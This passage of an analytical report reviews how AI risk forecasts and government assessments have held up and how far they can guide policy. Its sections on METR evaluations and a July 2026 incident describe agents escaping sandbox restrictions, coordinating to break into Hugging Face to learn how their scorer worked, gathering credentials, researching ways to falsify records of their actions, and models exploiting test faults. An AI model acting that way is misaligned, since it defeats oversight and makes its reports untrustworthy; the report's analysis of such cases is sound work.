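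Changing the list of experts can matter as much as changing the formula. Without the expert who said 50%, the arithmetic mean falls to 3.3%, which puts the risk in a different band. An assessment should therefore publish the individual answers, or at least their spread, and explain why it combined them as it did.

The choice of formula also makes studies harder to compare. Saeri and colleagues report arithmetic means, while FRI usually reports medians. Very high answers from some experts raise a mean more than a median, so they would make Saeri and colleagues' Delphi group look more worried than FRI's group even if both had given the same answers.

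### The 2022 tournament

FRI's tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were either specialists in the risks or superforecasters. The superforecasters had proved their skill only over periods of up to about two years. The median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

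The participants then spent four months discussing their reasons, with prize money for persuading others, and hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because they were unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast about 2100. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. In comments on the announcement, participants also attributed the lack of agreement to having discussed complicated subjects through written messages. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply.

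People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give them for nuclear weapons and pandemics. Knowledge of AI can't easily explain this pattern, which probably comes partly from a general sense of how dangerous the world is. If so, the gap between the groups is weaker evidence about AI in particular.

### What the forecasters got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology,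 so they were not sceptical of new technology in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly surveys specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Late in 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

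A reader's comment makes the jump look less dramatic. The test had only 15 problems, and four earlier models had each solved one. Together they had solved three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each extra problem adds nearly seven percentage points, so exact scores on such a small test are weak evidence of how fast AI is improving. Still, the experts did expect a score of 33% to take until 2030.

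Much the same happened in the spring of 2026, when FRI asked experts to forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, makes these measurements. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase was about 84% of the rise the median expert expected by the end of the year.

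*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), also reports the same survey's results on AGI. FRI used a demanding definition: a commercial system that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert's middle estimate for the date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The superforecasters' middle estimate was 2047. Superforecasters also expected models to complete eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Superforecasters in 2022 had been slower to expect AI progress, but these newer forecasts show that they are not permanent sceptics.

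A minister who hears only a median forecast, such as "2050", doesn't learn that the experts disagree a lot or how unsure each of them is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

### Why a good record may not carry over to catastrophes

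Accuracy on near-term questions did not settle the argument about extinction. When FRI compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk, the correlation was close to zero. The two groups were also about equally accurate overall, although their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed eightfold.

Forecasters can do well on most short-term questions by expecting trends to continue. FRI found that individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple programs, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. A catastrophe would be a sharp break from the trend, so skill at extending trends may not help much in predicting one.

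A single forecast of a rare event is also nearly impossible to test. The median superforecaster gave a 99.62% probability that AI would not cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 97%. If AI did cause extinction, nobody would be left to check the forecasts. If humanity survives until 2100, that outcome will favour the superforecaster's estimate by a ratio of only 99.62 to 97, or about 1.03 to 1, so an observer who started out undecided between the two would still be almost undecided.

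Errors in forecasting benchmark results matter for risk estimates that depend on when dangerous abilities will arrive. If experts expect an ability in 2030 and it arrives in 2026, governments have less time to prepare. But a person can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right that developers will keep the resulting systems under control. The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks is therefore a good reason to distrust their capability forecasts, but a weaker reason to replace their 0.38% risk estimate with the specialists' 3%.

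### Who takes part

People often specialize in AI risk because they were already worried about it. About 42% of the experts in FRI's tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a major danger. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. Nobody appears to have tested this, but if true, it would push the risk estimates up.

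The Delphi study has a similar problem. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey, and others volunteered to take part. If 30% of the people invited were very worried about AI and were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 46% of the respondents. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer may be more concerned than their peers, and that experts who rate only their own subjects may be especially concerned about those. They chose specialists anyway because generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is reasonable for ranking the risks, but it makes the absolute percentages less reliable.

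Staff at AI laboratories have the best access to unreleased models and the most to gain or lose from what people believe about them. Their incentives conflict, because a warning can make a company's product sound powerful but can also bring regulation. Karger, Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders may be exaggerating, or they may know things the panel doesn't. The panel's record on benchmarks makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

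Laboratory staff have information that nobody else has, so it is better to report their answers separately than to exclude them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) could do this because it surveyed AI company employees, academic economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public as five distinct groups. If company employees gave much higher estimates than everyone else, readers could see the difference and ask why.

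### What the authors stand to gain

A contractor may benefit from its own advice. Gladstone runs technical briefings on AI for government employees, and TIME pointed out that parts of its plan recommend heavy government investment in educating officials about AI. Gladstone could hope to win some of that work, although TIME did not report that it had. The advice may still be right, since few people would argue that officials already understood AI well enough.

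The Harris brothers defended themselves against a different suspicion, that they were hostile to the industry. They pointed to their earlier start-up, which had gone through the Silicon Valley incubator Y Combinator when Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, ran it. They told TIME that they loved the industry's habit of moving fast, but that it stops being appropriate when the possible harm is so large. This makes it less likely that they wrote the plan out of dislike for technology companies, but doesn't address the question of future contracts.

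Their co-author Mark Beall had already left Gladstone when the plan became public. That day he launched Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). The group told TIME it wanted to raise millions of dollars and get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. It did not disclose its funding commitments, and TIME's article includes no comment from Beall on whether his two roles conflicted. A sincere person would also campaign for a law after studying a danger, so this is poor evidence that he slanted the plan. But if the government had known of his intention, it could have asked someone with no such plans to check the recommendations on legislation.

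Press reports have also linked RAND as an organisation to philanthropic funders who are worried about AI, but the Department of Homeland Security sponsored the catastrophic risk assessment by Willis and colleagues. Willis and colleagues were also sceptical about AI takeover, which would be surprising if worried donors had shaped their assessment.

RAND answers concerns about its independence in general terms in a footnote to *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Senate testimony by one of its scientists, Alstott (2023). It states that it screens projects for conflicts of interest, trains its staff to avoid them, requires disclosure and names the funders of its published research. The footnote does not specifically address philanthropic money. Alstott, who was giving his own views, was far more alarmed than Willis and colleagues would be a year later. He told senators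 that existing AI models could help non-state groups carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. RAND's researchers evidently hold very different opinions, so it makes more sense to look at who wrote and paid for a particular study than to assume a house view.

### Safeguards

The most common safeguard against bias is a declaration of interests. Saeri and colleagues state that the core research team had none, and that some of the experts might hold positions with commercial or policy interests in AI. They also disclose that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but say that it did not influence the data or analysis. Readers can use these declarations to see where bias might arise, but they can't check whether it did, because the researchers collected the experts' answers anonymously and readers can't match an answer to an employer. Anonymity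 helps experts speak freely, so the best compromise is probably to publish results by type of employer.

A published protocol lets outsiders check the choices that shaped a result. Saeri and colleagues put their data online, so a critic who prefers medians to arithmetic means can recalculate the results. The UK government published the principles for the International AI Safety Report, which require its writers to say where and why experts disagree. In a numerical study, the spread of answers shows how much they disagree. A reader who sees that five experts' answers ranged from 0.1% to 50% learns more than one who sees any of the three averages. The spread doesn't show why the experts disagree, so it also helps to publish their reasons, or a written dissent like those the international report allows.

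Outside review can catch errors that authors miss, as happened with FRI's expert panel in 2025. FRI had asked panelists what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress in 2030. It reported the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. But someone who was certain that progress would not be rapid could still expect 23% of the panel to say that it had been. Readers on an online forum noticed the mistake, and FRI corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

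The readers could catch this error because FRI had published the exact wording of its question. A declaration of interests or a list of distinguished panel members would not have revealed it. A government that has to keep its questions secret could still show them to a reviewer outside the department and let that reviewer publish how many experts answered and how much their answers differed.

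## How well have the reports' claims held up?

Some claims in these assessments are wrong from the start, some are right until the technology changes, and many are too vague for any outcome to contradict. A single outcome can't disprove a probability between 0% and 100%. It can only make one forecaster's estimate look better than another's, often only slightly.

### A year without a catastrophe

The Gladstone plan includes informal estimates from a few experts at leading AI laboratories, who put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024 at between 4% and 20%, as Egan reported. No event that year clearly fitted the description.

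To see how much this proves, compare an expert who said 20% with a sceptic who said 1%. The expert gave an 80% chance to a year without such an incident, and the sceptic gave it 99%. The uneventful year therefore favours the sceptic by a ratio of

0.99 / 0.80 ≈ 1.24.

An observer who was undecided between the two at first should now give the sceptic a 55% chance of being right (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80)). For an expert who said 4%, the ratio is only 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03.

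More uneventful years would give stronger evidence, because the ratios for each year multiply. If the expert had put the risk at 20% every year, it would take about fourteen uneventful years to favour the sceptic by 20 to 1. This assumes the risk stays the same, which few people who were worried about AI in 2024 would expect.

In November 2023, Harris and colleagues also made their own forecast, that AI systems would "very likely" show at least some of a list of dangerous abilities within three years. That period has just ended. One of the abilities was directing swarms of autonomous agents, which arguably appeared in July 2026, when a single AI agent assigned work to hundreds of others during the attack on Hugging Face described below. Another was carrying out catastrophic malware attacks, which no AI system is publicly known to have done. The forecast probably came true as written, but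 it was easy to meet because it required only some of the abilities on a long list.

### Hours by 2027, days by 2030

A projection in the 2026 International AI Safety Report is much easier to check. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could complete software tasks that take human experts 30 minutes about 80% of the time, and that the length of task they could complete had been doubling every seven months. They projected that, if the trend continued, systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The trend comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, the organisation whose measurements the expert forecasters also tried to predict.

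These lengths are time horizons, which measure how long a skilled human would take on tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. In May 2026 METR published two time horizons for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, about 3.1 hours at 80% success and at least 16 hours at 50%. The projection uses the 80% rate, so only the 3.1-hour figure can be compared with it. A reader who used the 16-hour figure by mistake would think that AI had already reached two working days, close to the projection for 2030.

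Progress was still much faster than the trend implied. Suppose the 30-minute figure dates from August 2025, when METR added GPT-5 to its chart. Nine months later, a seven-month doubling time gives

30 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 73 minutes.

Mythos reached about 186 minutes, two and a half times as long. On the old trend, models would have reached that length in about February 2027. The 2027 projection therefore came true early, if "several hours" is read generously, and the 2030 projection is still unresolved.

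Bengio and colleagues said only what would happen if the trend continued, so they made no factual error. But the METR researchers had already written in 2025 that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, came out five days before the international report, too late for Bengio and colleagues to use.

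A horizon of 3.1 hours also doesn't mean that a model can be left alone with any three-hour job. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which has roughly the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *p* is 80% at 3.1 hours, *b* is about 0.84, and the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about half an hour. This is a rough extrapolation, because METR has too few short tasks to measure very high success rates well. It does help to explain why Bengio and colleagues warned that 80% is probably too low for much professional work.

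They also warned that the test tasks lack the complications of real projects, such as incomplete information. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between test tasks and real projects is large and growing. He cites OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI, in which the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, the projection holds for the tidy, well-specified software tasks it claimed to cover, but a minister who read it as a forecast about jobs would have been misled.

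### Why newer figures are hard to find

METR's main chart soon stopped being useful for the strongest models. When METR added Mythos to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate of "at least 16 hours" may therefore reflect the limits of the test as much as the model's ability.

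In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software, and once extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success would overstate the model's skill at the intended task, but counting it as a failure might hide an ability to break into computer systems.

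METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September using five hard tasks over ten working days, instead of relying on its usual suite of more than a hundred. Its main question had changed from how long a task the model could do to whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic.

New results came out on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also says in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design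 new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

This fits what Bengio and colleagues said about uneven abilities, and it leaves open how far progress in coding will carry over to other work. Their statement that nobody knew how much AI would speed up AI research has held up less well. Earlier in November, METR published a partly redacted study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the study found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase.

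The forecasts in the international report were about a threefold speedup, with six years of progress happening in two. A doubling at one company doesn't settle whether that will happen, especially since the baseline period is different, but it makes the superforecasters' estimate of 8% look low.

### How fast does computing power grow?

The British Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 contains what looks like a plain error. The UK government stated in it that the computing power used to train AI doubles every three to four months. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on data from the research group Epoch AI, give growth of about five times a year for the largest models. The doubling time is then

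12 × ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 5.2 months.

The British figure closely matches one in OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and Compute*, which found a doubling time of 3.4 months for the largest training runs since 2012. The officials probably took it from there, directly or through a later source. If so, they used a figure that described the mid-2010s reasonably well to describe 2025.

The difference of a month or two sounds small, but it compounds:

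| Document | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone survey, 2023 | 4 times | 6 months | About 1,000 times |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | 5 times | 5.2 months | About 3,000 times |
| Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 | 8 to 16 times | 3 to 4 months | About 33,000 to 1 million times |

Someone who used the British figure to plan electricity supplies or set a licensing threshold could be wrong by a factor of ten or more within five years. The error probably did little harm in the Analysis itself, because none of its scores depend on the figure.

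The international report isn't entirely clear about this either. Its summary of the chapter says training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, while the text says the present trend would give roughly 3,000-fold growth. At fivefold growth a year, the first figure takes three years and the second about five, so the two figures may start from different dates.

Such mistakes are easy to correct once somebody notices them. Two other examples are RAND's description of the EU's AI Act as "proposed" after it had entered into force and the international report's figure for savings from better algorithms.

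### The attack on Hugging Face

The hardest test of the reports' claims about autonomous attacks came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the AI agents got around restrictions meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the models weaker safeguards than its public products have, and the main model was an internal research model that it did not intend to release.

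Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The attack on Hugging Face began as cheating. Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They could already produce the right answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check their methods, so the attack did not improve their scores.

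OpenAI had chances to stop the intrusion earlier. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. An internal team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

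The published evidence is unusually detailed but limited. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on about one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They did not check OpenAI's own account.

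The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR had documented dozens more incidents of AI agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat.

### What the reports had said about such attacks

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real-world cyber attack from start to finish. That seems to have been true, and no one publicly reported such an attack for about another five months. OpenAI now says its agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

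Bengio and colleagues also wrote that agents could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause a loss of control, because they lost track of their progress and couldn't recover from simple errors. The July attack went on for days, but the agents left notes for each other and picked up work where others had stopped, so it doesn't show that any one agent had overcome those weaknesses. Their combined effort lasted much longer and achieved more than a test of a single agent would have suggested. Bengio and colleagues had mentioned the danger of collusion between agents, but said that the evidence was limited.

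Their judgement that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control is harder to assess. OpenAI regained control by stopping the tests and quarantining the main model, so the incident does not meet the definition. But the agents had been active in the rebuilt system for eleven days before the decisive alert. They had also researched ways to falsify records of their own actions, and had minor success in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The judgement still holds, but by a smaller margin than a reader would have thought in February.

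The warning that models exploit loopholes in tests held up very well. So did the UN panel's statement, published a week before the attack began, that nobody can guarantee that agents will follow instructions. By then, OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for seven weeks, but the panel couldn't have known this because the evidence was inside a company.

The attack is better evidence for the Gladstone report's claims than anything its authors had in 2023. OpenAI's explanation of the attack cites the same boat-racing game that the report used. Some agents also began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group later, which fits the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources. The attack doesn't show that more capable systems would resist being shut down, and it was far from a catastrophe.

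RAND's researchers could say that their conclusion still stands. They found no compelling evidence that AI could take control from humanity within 30 years, and a break-in at one technology company isn't such evidence. But they also called takeover scenarios "thought exercises", and some early steps in those scenarios, such as escaping restrictions and hiding the traces, have now happened.

The Australian survey came closest to describing the July attack in advance. Just under half of its experts thought agents that competently do something their user did not want were likely to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years. The attack shows that the threat is real, but it is weak evidence for or against that estimate, which depends on how much harm occurs and whether it occurs in Australia.

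### Britain's cyber judgements to 2027

The judgements of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are easier to check than most, because they have probabilities and an end date. In May 2025 it looked ahead to 2027:

| Judgement | Probability | Record by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will develop fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish | 25–35% | The July attack arguably qualifies, though nobody set out to develop it |
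| Skilled attackers will use AI to get better at finding unknown flaws | 80–90% | OpenAI's agents found and used such flaws, but there is less public evidence about hostile groups |
| AI will make intrusion more effective, so threats will become more frequent and intense | 95% or more | Attackers use AI and several kinds of attack have increased, but AI's share of the increase is unknown |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable, if defences lag or stay the same | 40–50% | No public measure settles this |

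How well the first judgement held up depends on whether the attack counts. The NCSC was writing about threats from attackers, and may not have meant to include an accident during a company's own test. If the attack does count, something the analysts had called "unlikely" happened. That doesn't prove them wrong, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. The outcome favours a forecast of 60% over one of 30% by a ratio of 2 to 1, which is weak evidence, though stronger than the evidence the uneventful year provides against the 20% estimate. If the analysts had said 5%, the ratio would have been 12 to 1.

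The third judgement is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than "almost certain" suggests. Bengio and colleagues list large increases in several kinds of attack, including a reported 87% rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks. They conclude that AI was probably a secondary cause of that rise, and that better detection may explain part of such increases.

In its earlier assessment, published in January 2024 and covering the period to the start of 2026, the NCSC expected AI to give attackers little or no help in moving through a network after breaking in. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. If that report is accurate, AI probably gave more help after the break-in than the NCSC had expected. By then the NCSC had dropped its assumption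 of no major breakthrough, so its analysts seem to have noticed that the earlier assessment was out of date.

### Claims that no outcome could refute

Many official statements can't be checked. The director of US national intelligence told the Senate in March 2026 that machines "may threaten to autonomously violate" Americans' interests. The July attack makes her warning look perceptive, but it wouldn't have been wrong if no attack had happened. RAND's rating of AI risk as "increasing" can't be checked either, because the researchers never said what level it was increasing from. Egan reports that four companies had said AGI could be reached by 2028, but since they said only that it "could", they won't have been wrong if it isn't.

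Vague claims can still be useful as warnings, but their authors can't build a track record with them, so readers can't learn whose warnings deserve the most attention.

### How often the reports are updated

Claims that were right at first can mislead people for years if nobody revises them, and the intervals vary enormously:

| Series | Latest edition | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gladstone plan | February 2024 | A single contract |
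| US catastrophic risk assessment | October 2024 | Ten years |
| NCSC assessment of AI and cyber threats | May 2025 | Sixteen months between the first two |
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis | July 2025 | Possibly four years |
| International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | About a year, with short updates |
| US Annual Threat Assessment | March 2026 | One year |
| UN scientific panel | July 2026, preliminary | About a year |
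| UK National Risk Register | July 2026 | When the evidence changes |

If time horizons double every four months, as METR's more recent results suggest, they grow eightfold between annual editions. Over the four years that may separate editions of the Chronic Risks Analysis, they would grow about 4,000-fold, though the trend may well not last that long. The Analysis's incorrect figure for computing power may also stay in print until 2029.

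Short updates help only if they cover the figures that have changed. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management, not what models can do. In the three months after the full report came out, METR added new models to its chart five times, and the last addition reached six times the report's 30-minute figure.

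## How far can a risk report support a policy decision?

A government can't decide what to do from a risk report alone, even if every claim in it is correct. Before acting on it, a minister needs to know how large the risk is, whether a proposed measure would reduce it, and whether the reduction would outweigh the measure's drawbacks. People often treat these as one question, as when they argue that AI could kill millions, so governments must license its developers. Someone could accept the premise and still think that licensing wouldn't work, or that a less burdensome measure would work as well.

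Most of the assessments are about the size of the risk. The British register and the intelligence estimates cover little else, and the UK AI Security Institute's capability tests cover one part of it. The assessments contain much less on whether measures to reduce it work. The Institute's tests of safeguards help by showing how long an expert needs to defeat a particular defence. The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues thought "pragmatic" measures would nearly halve the largest risks, but they were guessing about unspecified measures. Bengio and colleagues spend a chapter on risk management and conclude that evidence of its real-world effectiveness is limited, partly because few organisations report incidents or monitor results.

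Hardly anyone answers the question about cost. Harris and colleagues argued that their licensing system would spare most American AI developers, which indicates who would pay but not how much. Bengio and colleagues leave open what level of risk is acceptable and say it may differ between regions. That seems right, since scientists have no special authority over how much risk a country should accept in exchange for cheaper medicine or faster growth.

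### When does a measure pay for itself?

An invented example shows how the three questions fit together. Suppose a measure costs £100 million over five years and would cut by a quarter the chance of a £20 billion loss in that period. If the chance of the loss without the measure is *p*, the measure saves on average

0.25 × *p* × £20 billion = *p* × £5 billion.

This exceeds £100 million if *p* is above 2%.

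The British register's 1–5% band includes 2%. The measure saves an average of £50 million, half its cost, at the bottom of the band and £250 million at the top. An official who knows only that the risk is in this band can't tell whether the measure is worth buying.

More generally, the break-even probability is *C*/(*r* × *L*), where *C* is the cost, *r* is the share of the risk that the measure removes and *L* is the loss. If the measure removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 5%, and if it removed half, it would fall to 1%. Uncertainty about *r* alone can therefore move the break-even probability from one end of the band to the other. A government might learn more from a trial of the measure than from another estimate of the risk.

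The same arithmetic gives a rough value for better evidence. Suppose officials think that *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. If they buy the measure now, they lose £50 million on average in the first case and gain £150 million in the second, for an average gain of £50 million. If they could first learn from a study which case was true, they would buy the measure only in the second, and their average gain would be £75 million. The study is worth up to £25 million, less whatever the delay costs.

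The example assumes that a government should care only about average losses. Most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid one from which a country could not recover, so the break-even probability for a true catastrophe should be lower. The formula is little help for human extinction, because any probability above zero, multiplied by a large enough loss, justifies almost any expense. The decision then depends on how far one trusts very small or very disputed probabilities, and no report has settled that.

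### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of having to decide before there is good evidence. In the 2025 edition they wrote that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting might leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, for instance if capabilities advanced suddenly. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) quote this passage and base much of their argument on it in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a review that the state's governor had requested.

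The 2026 edition attributes the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to AI companies' private knowledge of their own systems. More research would help fill the gaps, but companies may have commercial reasons not to share what they know. Competition makes the dilemma worse, and so does slow legislation, because major laws typically take years while the best models improve month by month.

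The main argument for precaution is that some mistakes can't be undone. Nobody can recall a published model, for example. Waiting for evidence also favours whoever holds it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that tobacco companies weakened efforts to protect consumers by suppressing research on their products, but stress that they aren't accusing AI companies of the same motives. They also argue that evidence needn't come from harm that has already happened, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without seeing one explode. The comparison is a little unfair to sceptics, because physicists had a well-tested theory of what a bomb would do and nobody has a comparable theory for future AI systems.

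The case for waiting is that an early rule may regulate the wrong thing. Several existing rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which these rules don't count. A bad rule can also make people feel safer than they are, and companies that have paid to comply with it may defend it against better ones. Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to show that initial design choices can last for decades, which they take as a reason to build in safety early. But mistakes in an early law can also last for decades, which is a reason to be careful.

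Many of the recent documents recommend a course between these positions, which is to take cheap measures now, watch for signs of danger, and decide in advance how to respond. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to publish safety information, giving outside researchers access to models and collecting reports of harm. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes that governments track a few indicators, including how long AI systems can work alone and how much they contribute to AI research, and tie each one to a decision. Some AI companies have made "if-then" commitments of this kind, promising particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular capability.

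Triggers only work if somebody can tell when they have been met and respond in time. A rule that took effect at a time horizon of 40 hours would have been useless for several months of 2026, because METR's measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. If time horizons double every four months and a parliament needs two years to pass a law after the trigger is met, the horizon will have doubled six times, growing 64-fold, before the law exists. A government that wants to rely on triggers should therefore pass the law first and let the trigger bring it into force.

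The briefing also suggests a good question for anyone who wants to wait: do they expect the evidence that would change their mind to arrive while there is still time to act? It may well arrive in time for some harms, such as job losses, because statisticians can watch employment fall, but it probably won't for an engineered pandemic.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Robust decision-making, a method that researchers at RAND helped develop, is for situations where experts can't agree on probabilities. Analysts usually start with a proposed policy and test it against many possible futures, often thousands in a computer model. They look for the conditions under which the policy fails, change it to deal with those, and test it again. They want a policy that does tolerably well across many assumptions, even if it isn't the best under any one of them.

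Here is a small version with three policies, three futures and invented figures. Each cell gives the total cost in billions of pounds, including the policy and any damage from AI.

| Policy | AI progress stalls | Risk grows slowly | Dangerous AI arrives soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Incident reporting, with stricter rules ready to take effect | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Strict licensing now | 5 | 5 | 6 |

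One way to compare the policies is by regret, which is how much more a policy costs than the best choice for the future that actually happens. Waiting has a maximum regret of £14 billion (20 − 6), which occurs if dangerous AI arrives soon. Licensing has a maximum regret of £5 billion, which occurs if progress stalls. The middle policy has a maximum regret of £2 billion.

The table also shows how precisely a government needs to know the probabilities. Waiting has a lower average cost than the middle policy only if the chance that progress stalls is above 80%, and licensing does only if the chance that dangerous AI arrives soon is above 60%. Officials who disagree about the exact probabilities can still agree on the middle policy if they agree that both are below these thresholds.

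The result depends on the figures. If the middle policy cost £15 billion when dangerous AI arrived soon, because the stricter rules took effect too late, its maximum regret would be £9 billion and licensing would look safer. Analysts can also leave out the future that turns out to matter, or include one so far-fetched that it distorts the choice. But people can dispute a table like this line by line, which is hard to do with a general feeling that AI is dangerous or overhyped.

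Willis and colleagues recommended this kind of planning for all six catastrophic hazards they assessed, but did not do it for AI. The Federation of American Scientists says that its proposals, which include better testing, stronger defences and crisis planning, should be worthwhile whether AI turns out to be hype, an ordinary technology or superintelligence. That is plausible for most of them. Better cyber defences, for example, are useful in any case. But the briefing doesn't test the proposals against different assumptions or give their costs.

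### What governments did afterwards

Showing that a report caused a policy is much harder than finding a policy that followed one. The best evidence is an official document citing the report as a reason for the policy, or a measure that copies something distinctive from the report. Even then, the government might have done the same without it.

| Assessment | What followed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
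| Gladstone plan, February 2024 | No federal licensing agency | None found |
| US catastrophic risk assessment, October 2024 | No public sign of the required strategy or exercise | The law demands both |
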